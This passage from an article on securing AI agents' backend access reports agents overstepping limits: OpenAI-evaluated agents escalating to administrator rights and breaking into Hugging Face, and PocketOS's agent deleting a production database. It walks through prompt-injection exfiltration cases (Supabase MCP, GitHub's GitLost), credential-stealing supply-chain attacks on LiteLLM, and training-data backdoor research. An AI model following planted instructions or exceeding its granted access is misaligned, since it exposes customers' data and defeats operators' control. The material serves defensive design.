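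Suppose the developer gives the agent that account's administrator credential. In the first round, the agent can read and change all 40 tables, delete the backups, and edit the account's permissions and logs. One of the tables contains the payment key, so the second round adds the shop's account at the payment company, where the agent can use the key to refund any past payment. A third round adds nothing. One hidden instruction in a ticket could therefore lead the agent to expose every customer's data or delete the database, backups and logs.

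The agent only needs to read `tickets` and `orders` and add requests to `refunds`, and row-level security can limit all three tables to the customer whose ticket is open. A separate program would hold the payment key and issue the refunds, capped at what the customer paid for the order. The harness must set the current customer from a verified login, because a model that could set it could access any customer's records.

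| | Administrator credential | Three tables, all customers | Three tables, current customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Customers exposed | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1 at a time |
| Payment key | Can read and use | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Refunds | Any past payment | Requests on any order | Requests on that customer's orders |
| Backups | Can delete | Out of reach | Out of reach |
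| Permissions and logs | Can alter | Out of reach | Out of reach |

A careful developer might stop at the middle column. Park warns in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that ordinary database roles control which tables an agent can use but not which rows. He describes a support agent that posts a production database's authentication tokens in a public comment thread, using only tools and permissions its owners had approved. In the invented shop, cutting access from 40 tables to three protects the payment key and the backups, but the agent can still read every customer's orders.

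Even the narrowest design leaves some risk. A customer could plant an instruction in his own ticket and get a refund he isn't owed, up to the price of his orders. If someone has tampered with the model, it could misuse the records of each customer who writes in, but going one by one would take time, and somebody might notice before it had reached many of them.

### Three agents, with one credential or three

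When a company has several agents, the way it divides credentials among them matters too. Suppose it has three, each serving one system, and each with a 2% chance of compromise in a given year. (The 2% is also invented.)

If the agents share one root-level credential, a single compromise exposes all three systems. Assuming compromises are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, and the expected loss is 3 × 0.059, or about 0.18 systems a year. With a separate credential for each agent, a compromise exposes only one system, so the expected loss falls by about two-thirds, to 3 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.06 systems a year.

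But one attack might defeat all three agents at once, perhaps because they use the same model or read the same poisoned document. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, which the Safety and Reliability Society describes as several failures at nearly the same time from a single shared cause. If that is the only way the agents fail, the company has a 2% chance each year of losing all three systems, whether or not the agents share a credential. Splitting the credential therefore leaves the expected loss unchanged at 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 systems a year.

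The averages don't show the chance of losing all three systems in the same year. If the models are compromised independently, separate credentials reduce that chance from 5.9% to 8 in a million. If one attack compromises all the models together, the chance is 2% whether or not the credentials are separate.

Using models from different companies may not make the agents independent. Park reports that hidden text in a passport image led agents to leak other customers' records in tests with 13 models. The attack fully or partly succeeded against nearly every vendor's models. Real agents probably fall between the two extremes. If half of each agent's 2% risk of compromise came from a common attack, the expected loss with a shared credential would be about 0.12, still twice the expected loss with separate credentials.

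Removing unneeded access reduces the expected loss whether or not the compromises are independent. If each agent needs only a tenth of its system, and its credential covers only that tenth, the expected loss with separate credentials falls from 0.06 to 0.006. This holds only if the agent cannot regain the access by another path. The graph should show whether such a path exists.

### Do the numbers matter?

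Nobody knows the true chance that an agent will be compromised in a year, so the figure of 0.18 is too unreliable to use in a budget. The ratio of expected losses with shared and separate credentials is much more reliable. If each agent has a yearly chance p of being compromised and the compromises are independent, sharing a credential multiplies the expected loss by 3 − 3p + p². That is 2.99 when p is 0.2%, 2.94 at 2% and 2.44 at 20%, so even a hundredfold error in p changes the ratio fairly little. An attack that works on all the agents can reduce it to 1, so studying what the agents have in common would improve the estimate more than refining p. Each agent's reach can be worked out without any probabilities.

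A more practical objection is that three credentials are more work than one, and that each might leak by itself. Suppose every credential has a further 1% yearly chance of leaking. One shared credential then adds 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 to the expected loss. Three separate ones add the same amount, 3 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.03, because there are more leaks but each exposes less. The extra work could make people careless, but with these figures and independent compromises, the leak rate for each separate credential would have to rise to about 5% before the shared one was as safe. The calculation leaves out extra renewals and outages, which are real drawbacks of separate credentials.

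The most serious objection to separate credentials is that they may all be stored in the same place, where malware can collect all of them as easily as one. In August 2025, attackers tampered with Nx, a software package that programmers use to build their code. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the malicious version searched each machine for credentials and published them in repositories under the victims' own accounts. It also tried to run any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line tools on the machine, with their permission prompts switched off, to help find sensitive files.

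Separate keys in one process can still help against prompt injection if each agent has a few fixed tools and cannot read the harness's files or memory. They don't protect against an attacker who controls the process or the operating-system account it runs under, so the graph is worth drawing a second time, starting from that account instead of the agent. If all three keys turn up in the first round, they offer no more protection against this attacker than a single credential, and the lower figure applies only once the company runs the agents under separate accounts or on separate machines.

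## How an attack on the model reaches the backend

An attacker who compromises an agent can either make it send harmful requests with its own credential or steal the credential and use it from a different computer.

An attacker acting through the shop's support agent can do only what the agent's tools allow. Every request passes through the harness, which can log it, and the shop can end the attack by switching the agent off. An attacker who copies the credential can bypass the harness and send any request the database accepts, including kinds the agent had no tool for. Switching off the agent doesn't stop this attack, which can continue until the credential expires or someone revokes it.

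A defence against credential theft may therefore do little to prevent misuse. A broker is a separate service that holds the credential and makes requests for the agent. It makes theft harder, but a misled agent can still use it to make any request the broker permits. Narrowing the credential's scope limits the damage from both theft and misuse.

Attackers usually want something the model can reach, which in the shop's case would be the customer records and the payment key. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) class prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks like the one on Hardy's compiler. They criticise earlier surveys for treating the model as the attacker's final target when it is often a route to something else.

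### A support ticket that reads a private table

The much-discussed attack on Supabase's `service_role` was a demonstration by General Analysis, which Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, publicised that July. It used an imagined company whose database held support tickets and also a private table called `integration_tokens`. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* lists three roles in that database. Customers used a role that could only create their own tickets and messages. Support staff had a role that could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables. The developer's coding assistant connected as `service_role`, which could do anything. The attack went as follows:

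1. The attacker files a ticket through the public form. Its text is addressed to the coding assistant and tells it to copy the private table into the ticket. The database stores this as an ordinary message, which the customer role may write.
2. A developer asks the assistant, Cursor, to show the latest tickets.
3. Cursor's model queries the database through Supabase's MCP server. The newest ticket comes back, and the attacker's text is now part of the model's input.
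4. The model follows the text and produces two more queries. One reads every row of `integration_tokens`, and the other adds those rows to the ticket as a new message.
5. The database runs both queries, because `service_role` has permission for both.
6. The attacker reloads the ticket page and reads the tokens.

The attacker did not use their own role to read the private `integration_tokens` table. If the assistant had connected with the support staff's role, the database would have blocked it from reading that table, although the model might still have copied other customers' messages into the ticket.

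The attacker misused the assistant to read the table and steal the secret tokens in it. If those tokens still worked, the attacker could use them without the assistant, so closing Cursor would not have stopped the attack.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Users often create this combination by connecting several MCP servers to one agent, but Supabase's server supplied all three parts by itself. The trifecta describes data theft. An attacker who wants to destroy data needs only hostile text and an agent with permission to delete. PocketOS lost its database even though no hostile text was involved.

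### Supabase's answer

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) accepts that the scenario works and that connecting an agent to a production database without further safeguards can leak data, but it disputes two other points.

The demonstration was a test on an invented company, and Supabase writes that nobody had reported a customer's data leaking through MCP. The lack of reports is limited evidence that no leak had happened, because a victim might not notice an attack whose queries come from a legitimate assistant with a valid credential.

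Supabase also objects to the claim that its MCP server bypassed row-level security. It argues that the database enforced its rules throughout and that the server was running with higher privileges. Pomerium describes the same facts as a bypass. Supabase is right that PostgreSQL had no fault to repair, since `service_role` is exempt from row policies by design, so fixing the connection requires changing the role it uses.

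The reply describes defences that Supabase had already tried. Its engineers wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow any commands inside them. They tested this on less capable models, which are easier to mislead, to make sure even those would resist the attack. They also experimented with classifiers, models that look for dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

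Supabase also offers a read-only mode, in which the agent can't write to the database. Willison points out that this would have blocked the demonstration, because the model could not have added the tokens to the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, since the agent can read private data and include it in its output. In the imagined company, that output would go to the developer, not the attacker. But if the assistant can also send email or fetch web pages, the data could leak through those tools, which read-only mode doesn't restrict.

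Supabase prefers that agents work on development copies or anonymised records rather than production data, but it admits that many of its customers build directly on their production databases. It recommends that companies running the whole system themselves consider CaMeL, a design that separates untrusted text from the model that controls the actions.

### An issue that publishes private code

A demonstration from July 2026 shows that limiting an agent to read-only access can do little to protect private code. That year, the code-hosting service GitHub introduced Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets customers write instructions in ordinary language for an agent to carry out when an event occurs in a repository. Noma Labs, the research arm of the security company Noma Security, found a way to make such an agent publish private code and named the attack GitLost.

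InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma tested. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks for a change. The agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a public comment. It also had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

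Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) recounts how researchers posted what looked like an ordinary request as an issue in a public repository. The agent followed the instructions in the issue, read a private repository and posted the contents in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes the attacker as unauthenticated, so an outsider with no rights to the private code could have carried out the same attack. The agent could not change any of the private repositories, but the leak required only read access and the ability to post public comments.

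Assigning an issue, which is routine work, was enough to start the agent in this attack. The Supabase demonstration depended on a developer asking the agent a question.

Press accounts describe the problem differently. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats it as a flaw in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights blames a misconfigured workflow. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix it. These descriptions are largely compatible. GitHub can't patch a language model's inability to separate instructions from data, but whoever sets up a workflow that reads strangers' issues can deny it access to private repositories, and GitHub could make that the default.

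Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an earlier attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner that used the same method against GitHub's own MCP server. They also put their malicious issue in a public repository, and the agent that read it could see everything its user could.

Outsiders have also tried this on real projects. Microsoft (2026) observed prompt injection attempts, though not breaches, in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, the instructions were in an HTML comment, so a person viewing the issue in a browser would not see them, but the model would because it reads the raw text. Microsoft advises treating a workflow that reads such content as high-risk if it can also access secrets, read files or communicate externally.

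### Secrets in the context, the environment and the logs

A model can repeat any secret in its input, such as a password that a developer pasted in or a key in a configuration file that a tool returned. It can leak the secret through any output that an attacker can see, such as a reply, a public comment or the URL of a web page that the agent requests.

Keeping a secret out of the model's input is not always enough, because the harness may fetch the secret on the model's behalf. The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability Exposes Secrets via Serialization Injection* (2025) describes a flaw in LangChain, a popular software library for building agents. LangChain saves data as text and later rebuilds it, using a special marker to distinguish its own objects from ordinary data. Two of its saving functions did not neutralise that marker when it appeared in outside data. An attacker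 could use prompt injection to make a model's response include the marker, and when LangChain reloaded the response, it treated the attacker's data as one of its own objects.

Reloading such an object could pull secrets from the program's environment variables, because a setting that allowed this was on by default. This could happen even if the model had neither the secrets nor a tool for reading them, so a developer who checked only the agent's tool list would have missed it. Yarden Porat, a researcher at Cyata, reported the flaw in December 2025, and LangChain's developers released a fix that turned the setting off by default.

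Logs can expose credentials without any attack on the model. In March 2026 the makers of LiteLLM, a model gateway, found that it could write API keys to its logs. A model gateway passes requests from a company's applications to various model vendors and usually holds the vendors' keys. LiteLLM's customers can add their own checks to those requests. According to LiteLLM's incident reports, if a check returned the complete request, LiteLLM logged it, including any keys in the headers, in plain text. Administrators with access to the spending logs could read the keys, as could anyone with access to the system that collected the traces. An agent with permission to search those logs for the cause of an error could have read them too.

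### The LiteLLM breach

In October 2026, attackers stole a root-level credential from an agent platform and used it to add malicious code to software that other companies rely on. This was a real breach, unlike the attacks on Supabase and GitHub's workflows.

*How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) summarises the project's own analysis of the attack. LiteLLM's developers were running an experimental platform for AI agents, which needed a GitHub token so that the agents could open pull requests (proposals to change code). The token belonged to the owner of the whole GitHub organization, and nobody had narrowed its scope. On 27 May, somebody put a configuration file containing the platform's master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but "key revocation did not occur for the master key".

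On 10 October an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and extract the owner's token, which gave access to every repository in the organization. The attacker then pushed code that exposed the automated build system's secrets, and so obtained similar tokens belonging to two engineers. A release normally required approval from an account locked to a particular device, but earlier that week the team had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

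The result was version 1.107.0, which appeared on 21 October on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. It stayed there for about 100 minutes and was downloaded roughly 49,000 times. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this isn't a count of victims. The malicious code was in files that Python loads at startup, so it ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

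Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) lists what the malicious code looked for, including cloud logins, SSH keys and the saved logins of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. The code also tried to copy the credentials that LiteLLM stores in its database, though the researchers who analysed it caution that this doesn't prove it succeeded anywhere. Some of the theft clearly succeeded, because about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models could be billed to the victims' accounts. In a few environments the attacker also listed users, roles and access keys.

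Nobody had to mislead a model. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* calls the way in "ordinary". The mistake resembles the one at PocketOS, where a token made for a small job could do nearly everything. A token limited to one repository might still have let the attacker tamper with that repository, but it would not have given access to all the others.

It was LiteLLM's second compromise that year. In March, attackers had published two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the project believed the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that it used in its build process. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the company behind Trivy had replaced its credentials after an earlier intrusion, but not all at once, so the attacker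 could have used one that still worked to collect the new ones. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, although such a link doesn't show that anyone broke into that company's systems.

In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were safe. In October, the images under several of the usual tags contained the malicious version for more than two and a half hours. A customer who chose the official image because it had been safe in March could have installed the malware.

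A gateway is an attractive target because it holds so many credentials. Researchers at Obsidian Security found a separate set of flaws that could let a low-privilege LiteLLM user become its administrator and run code on its server. The developers had fixed them all by April 2026. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) reports that this access would have exposed the gateway's master key, its database password and every model vendor's key. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but the decryption secret is on the same server, so the encryption would not have stopped this attacker.

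An attacker who tampers with an MCP server could put instructions in its tool descriptions or take any backend credential it holds. LiteLLM warned in March that MCP servers and agent frameworks might have installed the malicious LiteLLM package automatically as a dependency. An agent's owner might therefore not have known the package was there.

### A model altered in training

An attacker may be able to change a model before anyone connects it to a backend. Much of the text that models learn from comes from the public internet, so someone who publishes text there may be able to get it into the training data. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input and then does something the attacker chose.

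Earlier research generally assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

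The number of malicious documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant across training sets, even though the largest was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. A larger training set therefore gives less protection than people had assumed. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. This could matter to a company that fine-tunes a model on old support tickets, because customers wrote many of them.

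The link between this result and a stolen database is an inference. The experiments show that a small number of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, but they don't show that anyone has planted one that misuses a company's tools. The largest model in the study was also small by the standards of 2026. If an agent did have such a backdoor, its owner would struggle to detect it, because the model would pass ordinary tests and the trigger might look like a harmless phrase in a customer's message. Even then, the database would still check the agent's role on every request.

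### One attempt or a thousand

Model developers often report a model's resistance to prompt injection as the share of attacks that succeed. A low rate can be misleading because an attacker may get many attempts.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

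1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a success rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

For the shop, each support ticket is an attempt, and a program can easily write a thousand tickets. An attacker who can reach the agent only once, perhaps through a single document it will read, has the much lower chance of success shown in the column for one attempt.

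Real attempts are rarely independent, and this can change the result a lot. Suppose one attack text in a thousand always works on a certain model and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 0.1%. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it a thousand times will almost certainly fail every time, while one who picks a new text at random for each attempt has the 63% chance of at least one success shown in the table. Once found, the working text succeeds on every later attempt, including against other companies that use the same model. Park's tests with a passport image suggest that a good attack may also work on other models.

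Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. If each failure has a 1% chance of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of succeeding before the block is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

That holds however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. These figures are invented, but they show why the 63% is too pessimistic for a company that monitors its tickets, though it may be about right for one that doesn't.

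Anyone who reads a published success rate should therefore find out how many attempts each attacker had. A fixed list of known attack texts is also easier for a model to resist than a person or program that studies each failure and tries something different. The rate may also depend on whether the developer tested the model alone or with a product's extra filters. A rate for an agent that browses the web may not apply to one that answers support tickets.

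### Would a more robust model be enough?

Some people expect models to become so good at recognising hostile text that tight permissions will no longer be worth the trouble. This view has some merit, because a better model reduces risk even if its permissions stay the same. If an attacker gets only a few attempts, cutting the success rate to a tenth cuts the chance of a breach to about a tenth.

Lowering the success rate of each attempt helps less as attempts accumulate. With 1,000 independent attempts, reducing the rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of a breach only from nearly 100% to 63%. But cutting what the agent can access to a tenth also cuts what a successful attacker gets to a tenth, regardless of the number of attempts.

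A larger problem is that several of these attacks don't depend on the model's judgement. A model that always resisted hostile text would have stopped the demonstrations against Supabase and GitHub, but it would not have kept the owner's token out of LiteLLM's platform, prevented LiteLLM from logging API keys, or stopped a poisoned package from copying passwords. It also wouldn't prevent mistakes that involve no attacker, like the one at PocketOS.

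Robust models are most valuable where nobody can narrow the permissions any further. An agent that looks for duplicate complaints has to read every customer's tickets, so its database role can't hide any of them. The shop's support agent needs three tables, so its owner has much less reason to rely on the model, since a success rate measured this month covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. The owner can check the agent's permissions by logging in with its role and trying to open the table with the payment key. If the database denies access, it will deny every request for that table made with that role until someone changes the permissions.

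## Choosing the agent's identity and cutting its permissions

A backend's permissions depend on the identity behind each request, so the choice of identity comes before the choice of permissions. If the shop's support agent logs in with its developer's account, no database rule can treat the two differently.

### Four identities an agent can use

| Identity | What the agent can do | Name in the backend's log |
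|---|---|---|
| A person's login | Everything that person can do | The person's |
| A shared service account | Everything that any of its users needs | The account's |
| The agent's own identity | What its job needs | The agent's |
| The agent's identity plus the requester's | Only what both may do | Both |

A person's login needs no setup, and an agent using it can't show that person anything they couldn't have opened alone. This prevents the failure in Wing Security's example, where a marketing agent showed its user information that the user couldn't have opened. But the agent can also do everything else the person can, and the log attributes its actions to that person. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules the option out for both reasons in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. Michael Scott, head of security at Immuta,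 which sells data-access controls, goes further in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He thinks an agent should get less access than the employee it works for, because it may find ways to do a task that nobody considered when setting the employee's permissions.

A service account that several agents share must have every permission that any of them needs, and cutting off one agent stops the others too. In the weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating started with a credential that many research workloads shared and escalated to administrator rights. OpenAI then withdrew that credential from new workloads.

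Thakker recommends that every agent have its own identity. If the agent does a job for the business, its own identity is enough. His example is an agent that sorts support tickets for the whole company, with read access to the queue and write access only to routing and labels. If the agent does a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and that person are permitted to do.

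This rule would have fixed the problem in Wing Security's example. Suppose the marketing agent may read sales totals and customer records, while the new employee may read sales totals and campaign budgets. When he asks why customers are leaving, the agent can use only the sales totals.

The rule helps much less against prompt injection, since A ∩ R is small only if A or R is small. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant could read the private table and presumably so could the developer, so intersecting their permissions would have changed nothing. The rule also needs a requester, which a job started by a timer doesn't have.

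When a customer writes to the shop, the requester is the customer, who may see only their own orders. The agent may read the `orders` table, so A ∩ R is the customer's rows in that table. A row-level policy can enforce this without any new technology.

### Proving who is acting, and for whom

Once a request passes through several services, each of them needs a reliable way to learn both names. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, adds a procedure to OAuth for this, known as token exchange. Suppose an employee named Maya asks the support agent about an order:

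1. Maya signs in, and the harness receives a token that identifies her.
2. The harness already has a token that identifies the agent.
3. It sends both tokens to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and specifies which system it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
4. The server checks both tokens against its own policy and issues a new token for that one system.
5. The harness attaches the new token to its request, and the order system reads both names from it.

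The main part of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "aud": "order-system",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the person making the request through the agent, and `act` identifies who is acting on that person's behalf. The `aud` field names the system that should accept the token, so a thief who copies the token shouldn't be able to use it elsewhere. A real token also includes an expiry time and a signature.

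Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the issued token names both Maya and the agent. If the harness leaves out the agent's token, the server can issue a token that names only Maya. The standard calls this impersonation, and it leaves the order system with the same problem as if the agent had used her password. A vendor can truthfully claim to support RFC 8693 in either case, so it's worth reading a token the server has issued to see whom it names.

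The standard also leaves the new token's permissions to the server's policy. It doesn't require the server to calculate A ∩ R, so someone has to configure that. The harness, not the model, should select the tokens to exchange, because an instruction hidden in a ticket might otherwise lead the model to select a manager's token. A database that accepts only a role and a password can't read such a token, so it needs a service in front of it that can.

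### Giving a sub-agent less authority

When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, the sub-agent can use token exchange to trade the token it received for a new one. The new token has the sub-agent's name in `act`, with the first agent's name nested inside. Scott complains that investigators often have only a log entry for a service account, from which they can't tell who authorized an action or why it was necessary. With the nested names, they can at least tell who authorized it.

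But they don't reduce anyone's authority. RFC 8693 tells a backend to consider only the current actor and to treat earlier actors as a record, so a token that has passed through four agents can be as powerful as the original. Any reduction has to happen at the authorization server during each exchange.

A sub-agent should have only the permissions that its part of the task needs and its parent already has. For example, the support agent might ask a sub-agent to look up a courier's delivery times on the web. If the sub-agent inherits permission to request refunds, any page it reads could trigger a refund request. If it can only fetch pages, a hostile page can still make it return a false answer, perhaps with an injection aimed at the support agent. But the attacker then has to mislead two models instead of one, and the sub-agent can't harm the shop's database by itself.

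Ordinary scopes are often too coarse for this. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two specifications that could help. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request more precise permissions than a named scope allows, such as permission to issue one refund of up to £30 on order 4417 instead of any refund. Transaction Tokens are a proposed way to carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents, so that authority shrinks as it is passed down.

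### What NIST has left open

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how existing identity standards should apply to agents. They wrote the concept paper for a NIST centre that builds example systems from commercial products, and they limited it to agents inside organizations, leaving out agents that arrive from untrusted outsiders. Among their questions were these:

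- How can anyone establish least privilege for an agent when its actions may not be fully predictable?
- How should an agent receive authority to act on someone's behalf, and how can it prove that it has this authority?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
- Should an agent's identity be fixed, or should it depend on the task?
- How can a log tie an agent's action to the person who authorized it, in a form that nobody can tamper with?

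The A ∩ R rule doesn't fully address the question about combined data, because it applies to each source separately. An employee allowed to see each team's total pay and member list could use an agent to work out a colleague's salary when that colleague joins or leaves a team.

The public sent more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. A separate NIST request for information about agent security drew similar answers. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that companies including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare wanted agents to have their own identities with limited permissions. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of these companies sell identity products, so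 they had a commercial interest in the answer.

In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles that Booth wrote with colleagues at NIST and the research organization MITRE. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current standards and products don't fully satisfy every principle.

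NIST plans to publish a practice guide with example systems that engineers could copy and details of how it built them. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed even the draft project description as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) A company connecting an agent this year will therefore have to settle these questions for itself.

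### The shop's permissions, starting from none

One way to set permissions is to take an existing role and remove what looks dangerous. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, it's safer to create a role with no permissions and add what the job needs. For the shop's support agent, the list is short:

| | Read | Add | Change | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tickets` | Current customer's | No | No | No |
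| `orders` | Current customer's | No | No | No |
| `refunds` | No | Requests on that customer's orders | No | No |
| The other 37 tables | No | No | No | No |

Administration is a separate kind of operation that the agent doesn't need, and it includes creating tables, granting permissions and managing backups. Reading can do more lasting harm than deleting, because a leak can't be undone even when a good backup would reverse a deletion. The usual ranking of these operations, from reading as the mildest up to administration, can therefore mislead.

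In PostgreSQL, the shop's developer could write the permissions and the rule for `orders` like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;

GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, subject, body)
  ON tickets TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, status, total)
  ON orders TO support_agent;
GRANT INSERT (order_id, amount, reason)
  ON refunds TO support_agent;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

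CREATE POLICY agent_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id =
         current_setting('app.customer_id')::bigint);
```

The new role starts without access to any of the shop's tables, and each `GRANT` adds one operation on the listed columns. The policy compares each order's `customer_id` with `app.customer_id`, which the harness sets from the customer's verified login before it runs a query. If the harness doesn't set it, the query fails instead of returning every customer's orders. `tickets` needs a similar policy, and a policy on `refunds` can limit refunds to orders the agent can read.

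Several details can catch a developer out:

- Turning on row-level security affects every ordinary role. The shop's website will suddenly find no orders unless its own role gets a policy too.
- Any role can change a setting like `app.customer_id`, even from inside a `SELECT` statement. If the agent keeps `run_query`, the model can set the value to another customer's number, and a filter that permits only `SELECT` won't prevent it. The shop has to replace `run_query` with fixed tools, such as one that takes an order number and returns a status.
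- PostgreSQL lets every role run newly created functions by default, and a developer can write a function that runs with its owner's permissions. An old administrative function of this kind could give the agent access that appears in none of its grants.

The shop should keep a test copy of the database, filled with invented customers, in a separate hosting account. The agent's role there should have a different password but the same grants as in production, so that missing permissions show up in testing. PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it deleted production data, which was possible because a token within its reach worked in both environments.

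The `refunds` grant separates proposing a change from applying it. The agent can add a request with an order number, an amount and a reason, but it can't set the `status` column, so it can't add a refund already marked as approved. The separate program that holds the payment key then checks each request and issues the money. Thakker suggests the same division for agents that manage infrastructure. The agent can draft a change and preview its effects, but the change must go through the same review as a person's before it is applied. The two steps need different credentials, and the agent must not be able to find both, as the attacker did at LiteLLM.

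### How far the cuts reduce the agent's reach

The administrator credential allowed four operations on each of 40 tables, or 160 in all, as well as control of the account. The new role allows three operations. It exposes a different number of the shop's 200,000 customers depending on the attack. The table uses another invented figure, 300 different customers writing in each day.

| | One hostile ticket | Tampered model, for a week | Stolen database password |
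|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose records leak | None but the attacker's own | Up to 2,100 | 200,000 |
| False refund requests | On the attacker's own orders | On up to 2,100 customers' orders | On any order |
| Deletion, payment key, backups | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |

A tampered model sees the records of each customer who writes in, so it could collect about 1% of all customers' records in a week. The exposure in the last column is much worse because the row rule relies on the harness to set the customer's number correctly. Someone who steals the password can connect without the harness and try one number after another, so the row rule no longer protects any customer. The grants still protect the payment key and the backups.

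The shop could close this gap by moving the database password into a small service that verifies a signed token for each customer and sets the number itself. Closing the gap is one of several reasons to keep credentials out of the agent's environment.

### Reading is enough to leak

A company that can't work out exact permissions may settle for making its agent read-only. This is valuable because it prevents the agent from deleting the database, but it does little to keep data confidential, as GitLost showed with private code. Nearly every agent writes some output, and anything the agent reads can end up there.

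The obvious way for a support agent to leak data is through its replies to customers. Thakker suggests that companies rehearse an attack in which a support agent processes a ticket with hidden instructions and, over the following week, includes other customers' records in its replies to the attacker, a few at a time. The scenario is hypothetical, but every step uses permissions that many support agents have. No request looks unusual, because the agent reads the same tables and answers the same people as usual.

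Fetching a web page is a less obvious way to leak data, because it counts as reading but the address can contain data. If malicious instructions in a ticket cause an agent to fetch a page whose address ends in a customer's name and order history, the website's owner receives both. At 100 characters per customer, a 2,000-character address could carry 20 customers' records, so 10,000 requests could carry all 200,000. A list of approved websites helps, but Thakker warns that an approved site may host material from strangers and that ordinary requests to it can still carry data.

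The owner of a read-only agent should check that everyone who can see what it writes is allowed to see everything it can read. The shop's agent passes this test once the row rules are in place and the harness takes the reply address from the customer's account, because everything the agent can read then belongs to the customer who receives the reply. An agent that can read every customer's tickets would fail unless its output went only to staff and it had no way to contact anyone else.

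### Tasks that nobody can foresee

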